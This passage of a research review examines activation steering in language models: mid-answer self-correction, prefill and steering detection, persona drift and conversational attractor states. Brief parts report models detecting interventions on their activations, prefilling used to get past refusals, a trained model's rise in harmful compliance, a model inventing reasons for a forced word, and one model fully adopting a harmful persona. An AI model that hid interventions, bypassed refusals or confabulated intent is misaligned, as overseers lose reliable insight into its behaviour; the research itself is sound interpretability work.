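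The last of these results shows how easily an effect of layer choice can be mistaken for an effect of model size. Larger models have more layers, so neither comparing models at the same layer number nor comparing them at the same fraction of their depth is clearly fair.

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gives one reason why a larger model might really behave differently. In trained models, small changes to the activations after the first layer hardly affect the output until they cross a boundary, where the output changes quickly. These boundaries sharpen with training and model size. A sharper boundary isn't necessarily further away, but it could make a larger model seem to resist a vector strongly at one strength and not at all at a slightly higher one.

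A model can therefore be "harder to steer" because the vector is short compared with the stream, because it is the wrong vector or is added at the wrong layer, or because later layers oppose it more. Only the last is resistance, and none of the comparisons between model sizes measured it. To measure it, one would add equally strong vectors, relative to the stream, to a small and a large model, then calculate how much of the later layers' output points against the vector. Ali and colleagues' results may still reflect such opposition, but they are very weak evidence that larger models have firmer characters. McKenzie and colleagues did see self-correction mainly in the largest model they tested, but those models were reacting to text they had already written.

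## What does the correcting when a model corrects its steered answer

Self-correction in the middle of an answer is the most striking form of resistance to steering, because the model puts it into words. McKenzie and colleagues described it in a preprint in February 2026 and later published a revised paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, with the same main numbers but a different explanation. The preprint attributed the corrections to circuits that check the model's internal consistency. New experiments in the revised paper separate the effect of the steering vector from the effect of the off-topic text it produces, and their results suggest that the corrections are mostly a response to the text.

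### How the experiment worked

The steering vectors came from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, much simpler network that learns to rewrite a model's activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each direction d belongs to one unit of the autoencoder, called a latent, and f is how active that latent is on the current token. Nearly all the f's are zero on any one token. Latents often have short labels describing the text on which they are active, such as "culinary terms". An experimenter steers with latent k by using dₖ as the steering vector, and ablates it by subtracting its current contribution, fₖdₖ, from h.

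McKenzie and colleagues asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or calculate compound interest. For each answer they drew a latent at random and added its direction at every token the model generated. They excluded the 100 latents most active in the model's normal answer, so that steering would pull the answer off topic. They also excluded the more abstract half of the labelled latents, which left concrete subjects such as Hawaiian tourism. Latents differ in how strongly they affect a model, so the researchers tuned each one's strength until the average first attempt fell to about 30 points out of 100.

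Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each answer wherever the text openly restarted, with a phrase like "let me try again", and scored each attempt on how well it addressed the question and avoided the steered subject. An answer counts as a recovery if the last attempt scores higher than the first. When four other models regraded 1,000 of the answers, the judges agreed 90% to 96% of the time on whether an answer contained a restart.

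In the probability transcript, the latent concerns human body positions, and Llama-3.3-70B's first attempt scores 0. The model then writes "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gives a mostly sound explanation, which scores 75. The recovery is only partial, since the new explanation still contains a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to the steering vector, which was still active.

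### How often it happens

The ESR rate is the share of answers that restart multiplied by the share of restarts that help. For Llama-3.3-70B, it is 7.4% × 51%, or 3.8%. In the four smaller models, at most 1.2% of answers contained a restart.

Of the 4,877 steered answers from Llama-3.3-70B, about 360 contained a restart and about 185 improved. Some of the roughly 4,500 others didn't need to restart, because the vector hadn't pushed them off topic. First attempts tended to score either very well or very badly, and they averaged 26.3. If a good answer scores about 90 and a derailed one scores 0, around 29% of first attempts were good and 71% had derailed. On this rough estimate, the model openly recovered from about one derailment in nineteen.

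In the other eighteen, the answer either stayed off topic or returned to the topic without the model saying so. McKenzie and colleagues tried to count these unannounced returns with a second judge, but it was unreliable. A person rated 40 of the answers, and those that the judge had scored at least 8 out of 10 averaged only 3.3 in the person's ratings. Some of those answers had never gone off topic.

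If a baseline character pushed back throughout, as in the active version of the overlay view, it would therefore have failed most of the time. But the team had set the steering strength so that the vector would usually prevail, and the 3.8% figure applies only to that setting. When they tried ten other strengths, restarts were most common slightly below the usual setting and rarer on either side, because a weak vector leaves nothing to correct and a strong one reduces the answer to repetition. With about 226 answers at each strength, the peak restart rate of 2.7% comes from about six answers.

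Some of the team's choices may have favoured ESR. They added the vectors at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B because recoveries were easier to interpret at that layer, although the available autoencoder was for layer 50. For the largest Gemma model, they chose the layer that produced more recoveries. A check with another kind of vector suggests that the mismatch between layers 33 and 50 didn't create the effect. The team made vectors from the model's layer 33 activations on the titles of random Wikipedia articles. With these vectors, the model recovered in 3.6% of 278 answers, which is close to the original rate, though it is only ten answers.

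They also generated every answer with a repetition penalty, which makes a token less likely once it has appeared. The penalty could help a model leave a steered subject by making that subject's vocabulary less likely as the answer goes on. The smaller models rarely recovered under the same penalty, so it can't be the whole explanation.

### The vector or the text

If the restart were a reaction to the vector, the model shouldn't restart without it. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by prefilling, which means writing the beginning of a model's answer and letting the model continue. They started Llama-3.3-70B's answers with the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers that had gone off topic, then let it continue without steering.

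| Condition | Answers | Share that restarted | Restarts that raised the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, after 500 off-topic characters | 200 | 7.0% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, after 1,100 | 192 | 13.5% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, after 1,500 | 177 | 11.3% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, after 2,000 | 109 | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steered throughout, no inserted text | not kept | 2–3% | about 50% |

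The last row covers the same questions. Its restart rate is below 7.4% because the team needed long stretches of off-topic text, which ruled out questions where the model corrected itself early. They didn't keep the counts by length for the steered answers, so the 2–3% is the least certain figure in the table.

The unsteered model restarted several times as often as the steered one, and nearly all its restarts worked. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart. The steering vector makes restarts rarer and less successful, presumably because it keeps pushing each new token towards the unrelated subject, even after the apology.

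McKenzie and colleagues wrote in their preprint that the correction is "triggered by detecting deviation from expected activation patterns". That is hard to maintain if a model with no steering vector in its activations corrects itself more often. In a lay summary for the conference, they instead attribute the visible restart, in many cases, to the model reading its own off-topic text.

This fits the inert version of the overlay view better than the active one. The unsteered model already tends to go back and fix bad answers, and steering partly suppresses that tendency. On the active version, it is unclear why the resistance would be strongest when there is no steering to resist. Even the unsteered model restarted in at most 13.5% of cases, though, and the table doesn't show how many of the other answers drifted back to the question without an apology.

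### What keeps the answer on topic afterwards

After a restart, the model has to stay on the question while the steering vector still pushes it off topic. The new text might be enough to keep it there, because language models tend to continue with the subject in front of them. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 recoveries by comparing average scores under steering in three conditions. Steered answers with no inserted text scored 8.7. When the steered model continued from supplied on-topic text of matching length, the continuation scored 30.4. The model's own text after its restart scored 54.5.

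The total improvement is 54.5 − 8.7 = 45.8 points. On-topic text accounts for 30.4 − 8.7 = 21.7 of those points, or 47%, which leaves 24.1 unexplained. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that ordinary text continuation can't fully explain why the model stays on topic. That may be right, but two less interesting explanations could account for part of the remainder.

Selection is one possible explanation for part of the gap between the conditions. The 447 answers are in the sample because their later attempts went well, whereas the continuations from supplied text probably included failures too. For example, if steered continuations scored 90 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, they would average 30, but the successes alone would average 90, even though the model had done nothing different.

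The context also differs, because after a natural restart it contains the failed attempt and usually an admission that it was a mistake. Later tokens can draw on both, and "I made a mistake" next to a passage about body positions is a fairly clear cue about what to avoid. The supplied text was on topic but, according to the team's description, had no such history. To test whether the history matters, an experimenter could insert a failed attempt and an apology from a different answer and see whether the steered model then scores closer to 30 or to 54. Until then, the unexplained half is more likely to be overestimated than underestimated.

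### The 26 latents

The preprint's claim about circuits came from an ablation. McKenzie and colleagues shuffled Llama-3.3-70B's normal answers to the 38 questions, so that a question about omelettes might be paired with an answer about changing a bike tyre. Using a search tool from Goodfire, the company that released the autoencoder, they then found 26 latents whose activity differed between the matched and mismatched pairs.

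Setting all 26 latents to zero during steering reduced restarts from 7.4% of answers to 5.5%, and recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. First attempts were about as bad as before. Ablating random sets of 26 latents, matched for how often and how strongly they were active, raised recoveries slightly to 4.2%, which is within the margin of error. The chosen latents therefore contribute to self-correction, but about three-quarters of the restarts happened without them.

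The preprint called the 26 latents "off-topic detectors" and presented the result as causal evidence for "dedicated internal consistency-checking circuits". The revised paper calls them "self-correction-associated latents", and the team does not claim a well-defined circuit for detecting off-topic text. Some caution was warranted, since eight of the 26 were more active on matched answers than on mismatched ones, and several others hardly differed. The latent that best separated the two groups has a label about transitions between definitions of technical terms, and the next best has one about acknowledgments sections in academic writing. Neither label has an obvious connection to detecting off-topic text.

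McKenzie and colleagues also tested 20 new questions, on subjects such as history and biology, with about 239 answers in each condition. The model recovered in 12 answers without ablation, 8 when they ablated the 18 latents that were more active on mismatched answers, and 7 when they ablated the other eight of the 26. If the 18 were detectors, removing them should have caused nearly all of the drop in recoveries. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the eight might inhibit or gate the rest. But removing all 26 left 9 recoveries, more than removing either group alone, and the differences are small enough that they could easily be noise.

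Across 146 recoveries, the latents were on average 4.4 times as active during the off-topic stretch as in answers that needed no correction, and their activity began to fall before the restart appeared in the text. Some of this difference is expected, because the search picked these latents by comparing answers that didn't match their questions with answers that did. Their activity shows that the network represents the mismatch, but not whether that representation prompts the restart. In the ablation, it partly did.

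### Asking for restarts, and training them

Restarts become much more common if the prompt asks for them. McKenzie and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed that it was going off topic. In Llama-3.3-70B this raised restarts from 7.4% to 31.7% and recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. First attempts were no better, so the instruction didn't stop the vector from derailing answers. About half of restarts still succeeded, so the extra recoveries came from the model restarting more often.

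In Llama-3.3-70B, all the other wordings tried also helped, including a statement that the model was being steered that named the latent, but the general instruction about going off topic helped most. If the main difficulty were identifying an intrusion into the activations, one might expect an exact description of it to work best. A rule about what to do with off-topic text is more useful if the text itself triggers the correction.

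Training produced a similar result in a smaller model. The team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write answers that drift off topic, admit it and start again. In one, an explanation of how to add fractions turns into a passage about Roman aqueducts. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on nine mixtures of these and ordinary answers, in which 10% to 90% of the answers were self-corrections. In the self-corrections, the training signal came only from the admission onwards, so that the model wouldn't learn to drift. They then adjusted the steering strength for each version so that first attempts were about equally bad.

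The more self-corrections the training data contained, the more often the model restarted, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. McKenzie and colleagues infer that real self-monitoring may require more than imitation, though they also mention that the vector might interfere with every correction to the same degree. The prefilling control supports the second explanation, at least in the larger model, where about 95% of restarts worked without the vector and about half worked with it.

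The fine-tuning also shows that a model can learn to restart its answers by training on examples in text, which must be possible for the compensation view to explain restarts. It doesn't show how Llama-3.3-70B learned to do this.

### Comparing words with an earlier plan

A model could also correct itself by comparing what it has written with what it had been about to write. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models can make this comparison. Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in the model's answer with a random word, such as "bread". In the next turn, the user asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Normally the model apologised and called it an accident.

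Lindsey then ran the conversation again and added a vector for "bread" on the tokens of the original sentence, before the forced answer. Claude Opus 4.1 apologised less often and tended to claim that it had meant to say "bread", making up a reason. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the effect appeared only when the vector was added at layers slightly past the middle of the network. Lindsey used a vector for an unrelated word as a control, to check that the effect depended on the match with the forced word. Adding the matching vector later, on the user's follow-up question, didn't reduce apologies either.

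So the model's verdict depends partly on activations it computed before the word appeared, and a false trace of the word in those activations can mislead it. This is good evidence that some models can compare text with an earlier internal state. Lindsey points out, though, that the experiment used few prompt wordings and an artificial intervention. Claude models also receive training against prefilled answers, which people use to get around their refusals. And the experiment doesn't show spontaneous correction in the middle of a steered answer, because the model was answering a direct question.

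G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, ran a related test on Llama-3.1-70B, the predecessor of the model that shows the most ESR. They asked it to think of a food and explain why the food was interesting, and began its answer with "Haggis is". The model then had to report whether somebody had prefilled the beginning of its answer, and it usually reported correctly that somebody had. Next they replaced the cached keys and values of the question's tokens with those from a question that asked the model to describe haggis. The probability that the model reported a prefill fell below 1% for four of the five subjects tested and to 16% for the fifth. The swap worked even when they made it after the model's answer, just before the verdict.

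G. and Lindsey interpret this as a comparison between the answer and an intention stored at the question's tokens. But the new cache contained a different question as well as a different intention, and an answer about haggis fits a request to describe haggis. The best evidence for a stored intention is the model's original report that the word wasn't its own, even though haggis is a good answer to a request for a food.

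This suggests where the correct task might survive during ESR while the vector is active. McKenzie and colleagues added the vector at the tokens the model generated, so the cache for the question's tokens should have been unaffected, and every later token could attend to it. On this account, the model can compare an unaltered record of the question with a growing answer that doesn't fit it. Lindsey's result suggests a test. If this comparison matters, adding the vector at the question's tokens too should make restarts rarer, even when the off-topic text is the same.

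### Does detecting a vector help a model resist it?

A model might also detect the vector directly. *Steering Awareness* trained seven models to report whether their activations contained an added vector and which concept it stood for. The training set covered 500 concepts and included clean prompts, random noise vectors, and prompts that suggested the wrong concept. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected vectors for new concepts 95.5% of the time, up from 7.9% before training. It named the concept 71.2% of the time and had no false alarms on clean prompts.

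The trained models were easier to steer. In a test with 150 factual questions, each vector pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer. Averaged over six strengths, the share of responses that gave this wrong answer rose after training in all five models tested, from 14.1% to 39.6% in Gemma 2 9B and from 24.2% to 28.6% in Qwen 2.5 7B. This is partly because the original models often became incoherent under strong steering, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. An incoherent answer doesn't count as a success for the vector, and at the highest strength 55% of Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent before training.

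The training also damaged the models in other ways. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of a set of harmful requests without steering, up from 1%. A model damaged like this may follow a vector for reasons unrelated to detection. The training also rewarded the models only for reporting the steering, never for answering correctly despite it, so the experiment can't rule out that a model could learn to use what it detects.

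The models also hadn't learned to recognise disturbed activations in general. They detected vectors close in direction to those in training and missed nearly all others, including random vectors of the same length. A mechanism like this couldn't explain ESR, which occurred with hundreds of unrelated directions and without any training on steering. Models can therefore detect steering without correcting their answers, and in the prefilling control they made corrections when there was no vector to detect.

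### The question or the character

In these recoveries, the model returns to the subject of the question. The 38 questions ask for practical or mathematical explanations, and the judge scored whether the answer addressed them and avoided the steered subject. The 26 latents came from comparing answers that fit their questions with answers that didn't. Instructing the model to stay on topic quadrupled the restarts. The scoring would not distinguish the assistant from another character, such as HAL 9000, that restarted and answered the same question.

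Research on prefilling without steering gives better evidence that something like a character can reassert itself. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text that argued for the other option, and recorded whether the model went back to its usual choice or at least moved away from the inserted one. Both options answer the question, so going off topic can't trigger the return.

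Claude Opus 4.5 resisted inserted text 48.6% of the time when the text was written as the model's own reasoning. It often resisted text that it did not identify as foreign when asked. Across models and types of insertion, the correlation between detecting the text and resisting it was only 0.08. Rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made Claude models more likely to identify it as foreign, but had little consistent effect on whether they followed it. Resistance depended on whether the text went against the model's usual preference. The odds of resisting were 6.5 to 32.4 times higher when it did, depending on the model.

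Wang and colleagues suggest that the models were reverting to stable behavioural tendencies, which is about as close as any of these experiments come to a return to baseline character. But a preference for indie games is a very small part of character, and the intervention was in the text. The network computed the activations behind its final choice as it normally does, so the result shows only that a page of contrary argument doesn't always override a preference. A steering vector for blockbusters, applied to every token, would act on the process that produces the preference.

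G. and Lindsey offer some evidence on whether the default assistant has a special status. They measured how certain Llama-3.1-70B was of each next token in text it had written itself, under eight personas. It was most certain when it was playing the same persona that had written the text. For example, it was most certain of text written as a pirate when it was playing the pirate. Of these matching pairs, the default assistant had the highest certainty. The model's familiarity with its own text therefore depends mostly on the persona the conversation has set up, as the persona view would predict, with an extra advantage for the persona it was trained on most in post-training.

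ESR is unlikely to show whether a model is defending a character, because McKenzie and colleagues started with a filter meant to exclude abstract latents. These include latents for conversational style, such as one for refusing a request diplomatically. They say that models struggle to recognise abstract steering as abnormal. This makes sense if models restart when their text visibly fails to answer the question. A flattering explanation of how to add fractions still answers the question, so the model has no mistake to correct.

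## Whether steering fades as an answer or conversation grows longer

When Llama-3.3-70B corrects a steered answer, it does so within a single sentence. Steering might also wear off gradually over a long answer or conversation, which would better fit a slow return to the model's baseline character.

Researchers have looked for fading in three kinds of experiment that are easy to confuse. In the first, they steer only the first token or first few tokens of an answer. In the second, they add the vector throughout. In the third, they use no steering and instead give the model a written instruction to play a character. Only the third kind shows a clear drift back towards the default, with the model playing the character less faithfully as the conversation goes on.

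### Steering only the first tokens

Zhu and Zhu start steering at the last token of the prompt, and in the shortest version they steer only that token. In one example, they steered it towards safe behaviour in OLMo 3 7B when the prompt asked how to synthesise an opioid. The model's next word was "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering. Steering for longer generally gave them only a little more control and lowered the model's accuracy on a knowledge test further.

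A refusal is easy to keep up, since almost any sentence that follows "Sorry" will be part of one. Answer format is a harder test. Zhu and Zhu built vectors for two ways of writing the last line of a maths solution, with the answer in a box or in plain text, and let the models write up to 4,096 tokens. The early steering still affected the last line. They suspect that the models box their answers by default, which would make plain text the harder format to maintain. On that format, steering worked better than a written instruction. If the default pulled steadily against earlier steering, the boxes would probably have returned by the end of the reasoning, although answer format is only a tiny part of a model's baseline.

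A short push isn't necessarily a small one. Zhu and Zhu chose the strength separately for each duration, from values between a hundredth of the average length of the residual stream and ten times that length. They also worked out how strong a push at one position must be to replace weaker pushes at several:

β = λ × (attention to all the steered positions) / (attention to the one position)

Suppose an experimenter steers ten positions at a strength of λ = 0.1 each, and a later token attends equally to all ten. Steering only one of them would take a strength of β = 0.1 × 10 = 1 to have about the same effect on the later token's attention output. Of the strengths tested on OLMo 3 7B, the one given by this formula came closest to matching the attention output. Some of the apparent persistence therefore comes from applying stronger steering at a single position.

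In earlier work, Scalena and co-authors (2024) set the steering strength afresh at every token. Their method compares the model's probabilities for the next token with and without a strong vector, and steers in proportion to the difference. According to Zhu and Zhu, the resulting strength was concentrated early in the answer. This does not by itself show that steering decays. The difference measures how much the vector would still add, so the strength can fall because the steering has already taken effect. Once an answer is under way in Italian, for example, a vector for Italian changes little, because the model would carry on in Italian anyway.

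Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, made the strength fall on purpose. Adding a sparse-autoencoder direction at constant strength often made Gemma 2 models repeat a single word. Xie therefore reduced the strength at each step t:

αₜ = α × (1 / (1 + ωt))ᵏ

For the 2-billion-parameter model, Xie started at a strength of 600. If ω is 1 and k is 3, the strength is 600 on the first token, 75 on the second and 22 on the third. It falls below 1 on the ninth, which is close to the eight or nine steps Xie describes. This brief steering along a direction linked to reasoning was enough to make the models work through maths problems step by step.

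Both results fit the persona view's prediction that steered text strengthens the change steering started. They don't show that the text alone causes this strengthening, because Berg and Kaiser's results suggest that altered states in the cache can also contribute.

### A vector that stays on

Vitenko provides the most detailed record of steering over a single long answer. Vitenko steered Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, away from expressions of doubt such as "Wait" and "Let me verify", adding the vector at every paragraph break and scaling it to the same length as the activation. Vitenko then counted how many paragraphs began with doubt in the answers to 120 questions, most of them school maths. For comparison, Vitenko also ran the model without steering and with a random vector of the same length.

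| Position in the answer | No steering | Steered | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st–5th paragraph | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6th–10th | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| 11th–15th | 39.0% | 0.3% | 41.5% |
| 16th–20th | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| 21st–30th | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| 31st–50th | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

Without steering, the model expressed more self-doubt after the first few paragraphs, so the vector had a stronger tendency to overcome later in the answer. It still removed 99% or 100% of the doubt at every position. If the model's baseline disposition resisted steering more as the answer went on, we might expect the vector to have removed a smaller share of the doubt in later paragraphs.

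The result is weaker evidence against fading than it looks. Each paragraph follows a fresh push, so the table shows that the fortieth push works about as well as the first, but not how long a single push lasts. The steered values are also so close to zero that they could hide a real decline in the vector's effect. The table would look the same if the vector cut the chance of doubt to one in 100,000 at the start but only to one in 1,000 by the end. In another test, at a quarter of this strength, steering removed only about half the doubtful paragraphs, so counting them by position at that strength would be a more sensitive test.

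The count also covers only English words, so it would miss any doubt expressed in Chinese. On hard competition problems, full-strength steering made the same model switch into Chinese in 37% of its answers. Steered answers are shorter too. In a similar test, the average fell from about 2,160 tokens to 1,240. Fewer steered answers therefore reach the fiftieth paragraph, and those that do may be unusual.

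In a separate test, Vitenko delayed the start of steering. Answers were 49% shorter when steering began at the first paragraph break and 44% shorter when it began after 1,024 tokens. Some of that gap must come from having less of the answer left to steer, so a thousand tokens of the model's ordinary reasoning did little, if anything, to weaken the vector's effect.

### Steering that breaks the text

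Leaving a steering vector on causes another problem, because each application alters the keys and values stored in the cache. Vitenko cites 2026 work by Kang and co-authors in which these changes accumulated, so steering at every token made the output incoherent after a few turns.

To check for this, Vitenko ran 789 steered answers, about 1.93 million tokens in total, through the model twice, once with the vector and once without. For tokens right after a steered paragraph break, the vector changed the probability by a median factor of 793. It could affect the other tokens only through the cache, and for 99.1% of them the probability changed by no more than a fifth.

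Vitenko suggests that the edits didn't accumulate because they affected only 3% to 5% of tokens. That would explain why Berg and Kaiser, who steered whole passages, got a different result. Their measure, a preference between two arbitrary labels, may also have been more sensitive to small changes.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested steering over 20-turn conversations in which the cache persisted. It steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts and followed the first request with 19 questions that could be about anything but depended on the earlier turns. A reply counted as a success if it was both fluent and on the steered concept. The success rate of the paper's own method fell from 93% to 80% over the conversation. Contrastive activation addition fell from 36% to 10% as the model got stuck in repetition loops. A written instruction in the system prompt,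 with no steering, fell from 91% to 71%.

These similar declines have different causes. With the paper's own method, the share of replies on the concept rose from 95% to 98% while the joint score fell, so replies that were on the concept but not fluent must have grown from about 2% of the total to about 18%. The steered model kept to the concept more closely but wrote worse. Under the system prompt, the text stayed fluent but drifted from the concept. Judged by the joint score alone, steering and prompting both appear to fade, but only the prompted model was moving back towards its usual behaviour.

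The evidence is limited to one model and five concepts, and the team that developed the winning method also designed the test. They tuned each steering method on the first turn, so some methods might have lasted longer with a gentler setting.

Steered text can also break down without a long conversation. In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, Jumle (2026) recorded the change that a remark such as "I'm vegetarian" makes in a model's activations and added it back in a later conversation. No reply was longer than 120 tokens. On a scale from −1 to 1, steering at a modest strength moved the recommendations towards the user's taste by 0.20 in the smaller of two Qwen models and 0.11 in the larger. With the remark itself in the context, the scores were 0.72 and 0.81. At double the steering strength, 61% of the smaller model's replies and 41% of the larger model's were incoherent,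 compared with 14% and 3% without steering. Other judging models were less strict about coherence and found a larger benefit at the doubled strength.

Jumle's explanation also helps with long conversations. When a remark is in the context, the model attends to it again for each new token and uses what is relevant to the current question. An instruction can lose influence as attention is spread over more text. A stored vector is a fixed average that pushes equally hard even when the answer already complies, so incoherent text is a likelier failure than fading.

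### Personas set by instruction

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that prompted personas faded over more than 100 rounds and the models returned to their default character. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) measured this drift in a larger study, *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*. They prepared 100 scripts of user messages, each 100 turns long, on entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. They ran every script on three models under three conditions (no persona, a sarcastic persona and a cold, machine-like persona) and collected 90,000 replies.

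DeepSeek-V3, one of the three models under test, also served as the judge. Guided by examples of human ratings, it scored each reply from 1 to 7 on five scales. The analysis used the scales for harm, negative emotion and inappropriateness for the sarcastic persona, and the scales for empathic language and human-likeness for the cold one. It then measured the gap between a persona's reply and the same model's default reply to the same message at the same turn. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

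| Persona | Model | Gap early on | Gap late | Share of the gap that closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 58% |
| Sarcastic | GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 61% |
| Sarcastic | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 4% |
| Cold | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.71 | 1.96 | 28% |
| Cold | GPT-4o-mini | 2.61 | 2.12 | 19% |
| Cold | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.97 | 2.51 | 15% |

Every gap shrank, but by very different amounts, and Gemini's sarcasm hardly changed. Gemini also complied with a deliberately harmful persona in all 100 trials, while DeepSeek always blocked it and GPT-4o-mini always refused or overrode it. Gemini may simply follow persona instructions more persistently. If so, how quickly a persona fades reflects how a model treats its instructions at least as much as the strength of its default.

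Some of the convergence came from the default moving towards the persona. DeepSeek's cold replies became warmer by 0.82 points on both scales over the 100 turns, while the gap between them and the default replies narrowed by 1.15. If nearly all the cold replies scored below their matched defaults, the default must have cooled by about 0.33 points, which is more than a quarter of the change in the gap. The same calculation gives about 0.2 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.3 for Gemini. For the sarcastic personas of DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, nearly all the convergence came from changes in the persona's replies.

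The drift was also stronger in conversations about serious subjects. For the sarcastic persona, the gap closed by about 0.67 points in conversations about entertainment and by 1.55 in the other three areas. For the cold persona, it closed by 0.29 and 0.62. Reani and colleagues interpret this as the effect of providers' training, which makes warmth and politeness hard to switch off. They could be right, but sarcasm is also less likely to follow a description of an illness in any text, so under the persona view we would expect the same pattern even without special training on medical conversations.

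This study, like the earlier one, used prompted personas and added nothing to the activations, so it is not evidence about steering. Some of the drift may also have a simpler cause. The experiment used a sliding window, which passes the model only part of a long conversation. If the persona instruction or its sample exchanges fell outside the window, the model would have gone back to its default for lack of an instruction. Gemini's steady sarcasm suggests that this can't be the whole explanation, unless its own earlier sarcastic replies were enough to keep it sarcastic.

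### Steering as a prior, context as evidence

One simple model accounts for both fading and persistence. The persona view treats the choice of character as a bet, which the conversation updates. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a precise version of this idea. They propose that a model has a degree of belief in each character it might be playing, that steering changes the starting belief, or prior, and that text in the context adds evidence:

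log-odds of the character = prior + steering + evidence

This is the earlier sum b + e − s, rewritten to give the odds in favour of the steered character instead of the default. The steering term doesn't depend on the input.

In one study, researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether various statements were something it would say. They first showed it up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant had answered as a psychopath, a narcissist or one of three other characters, and they steered it towards the character at different strengths. As the number of examples N grew, the probability of an in-character answer rose slowly, then sharply, then levelled off. Steering changed the number of examples at which the sharp rise came. In the researchers' mathematical model of these results, evidence grows in proportion to a power of N smaller than 1, so each example adds less than the one before. The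 model's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama's actual probabilities.

Suppose the character's prior log-odds are −6, a chance of about 0.25%, and N examples add √N. Without steering, it takes 36 examples to reach even odds, because √36 = 6. A vector that adds 4 reduces this to four examples, because −6 + 4 + √4 = 0. With 16 examples, the log-odds are −2 without the vector and +2 with it, which correspond to chances of 12% and 88%.

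Bigelow and colleagues tested examples they supplied, not a model's own output over a long conversation, so extending the sum to fading is a further inference. The numbers below are invented. Suppose an operator steers throughout with a vector that adds 8, raising the log-odds from −6 to 2. The steered character starts with an 88% chance.

- If the user's ordinary requests are the main evidence, and after N turns they have subtracted 0.4 × √N, the odds are even at turn 25. By turn 100 the log-odds are −2 and the character's chance is 12%. The steering seems to have faded.
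- If the model's own steered replies are the main evidence, and they add 0.4 × √N, the log-odds at turn 100 are 6 and the chance is 99.8%. The steering seems to have taken root.

The vector contributes 8 throughout in both cases, and nothing resists it. The default returns in the first case only because the conversation keeps adding evidence for it. Because probability changes fastest near even odds, a slow accumulation of evidence could also look like an abrupt return. For example, when the log-odds fall from 1 to −1, the probability of the steered character falls from 73% to 27%.

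The same sum applies when steering is brief. Removing the vector lowers the log-odds by 8, but the text the model wrote under steering can offset that drop. If its opening words added 8, as "Sorry" might for a refusal, the character keeps its 88% chance. If they added only 3, the log-odds are −3 and the chance falls to about 5%. A persona set by instruction is part of the evidence term from the start, so later text can outweigh it.

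The example leaves out a feedback loop that occurs in real conversations. A model that is probably in character will probably write text that suits the character, which makes the character still more likely. If the default is more likely than the character, the same process favours the default. A long conversation should therefore tend to settle firmly into either the character or the default, and small differences near the beginning could decide which.

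The sum can't account for the repetition loops seen in the 20-turn experiment, because it covers only the character and its absence, and a model that repeats one word fits neither. It also doesn't show what the prior consists of. A default with a starting lead of 6 will return whenever the evidence and the vector no longer outweigh that lead, whether the lead reflects an underlying character or merely the most common pattern in training.

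### Where long conversations settle

If a long conversation drifts towards a stable state, it matters whether that state is the model's default. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one copy in favour and one against. They turned each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and style, and subtracted the average for the topic. Different models' replies started in the same area, but over the debate each model's replies moved towards their own region. The same happened when the copies had no side to defend, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like, by analogy with the states a physical system settles into.

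Their summary score is less informative than it looks. For each model A, it divides the average squared distance between A's final replies and those of the nearest other model, B, by A's own spread. They treat any value above 1 as a sign that A's region is separate. But the score always works out as

1 + (B's spread) / (A's spread) + (squared distance between the two centres) / (A's spread)

Every term is positive or zero, so the score can't fall below 1. Two groups with equal spread that overlap exactly would score 2. The reported values run from 1.50 to 4.08, and four of the eight are below 2. The plots of the conversations and the repeated runs are better evidence that each model has its own region.

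The experiment didn't compare these regions with the models' ordinary answers to a user. Its results suggest that they differ, because the replies began close together and ended apart, so the late replies were unlike the early ones. A better-known example also shows models moving away from the default assistant character. In 2025, Anthropic reported that copies of Claude Opus 4 talking to each other moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols in about 90% of conversations, which it called a "spiritual bliss" state.

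Ko and Geiping mention one proposed explanation, that each copy returns the other's tendencies slightly more strongly. If every reply amplified a tendency by 10%, it would be nearly seven times as strong after 20 replies. This is the same feedback described in the previous section, except that two copies supply the evidence. It can move a model far from where it started. Emotional conversations can also do this, and Lu and colleagues saw models drift from the Assistant during them.

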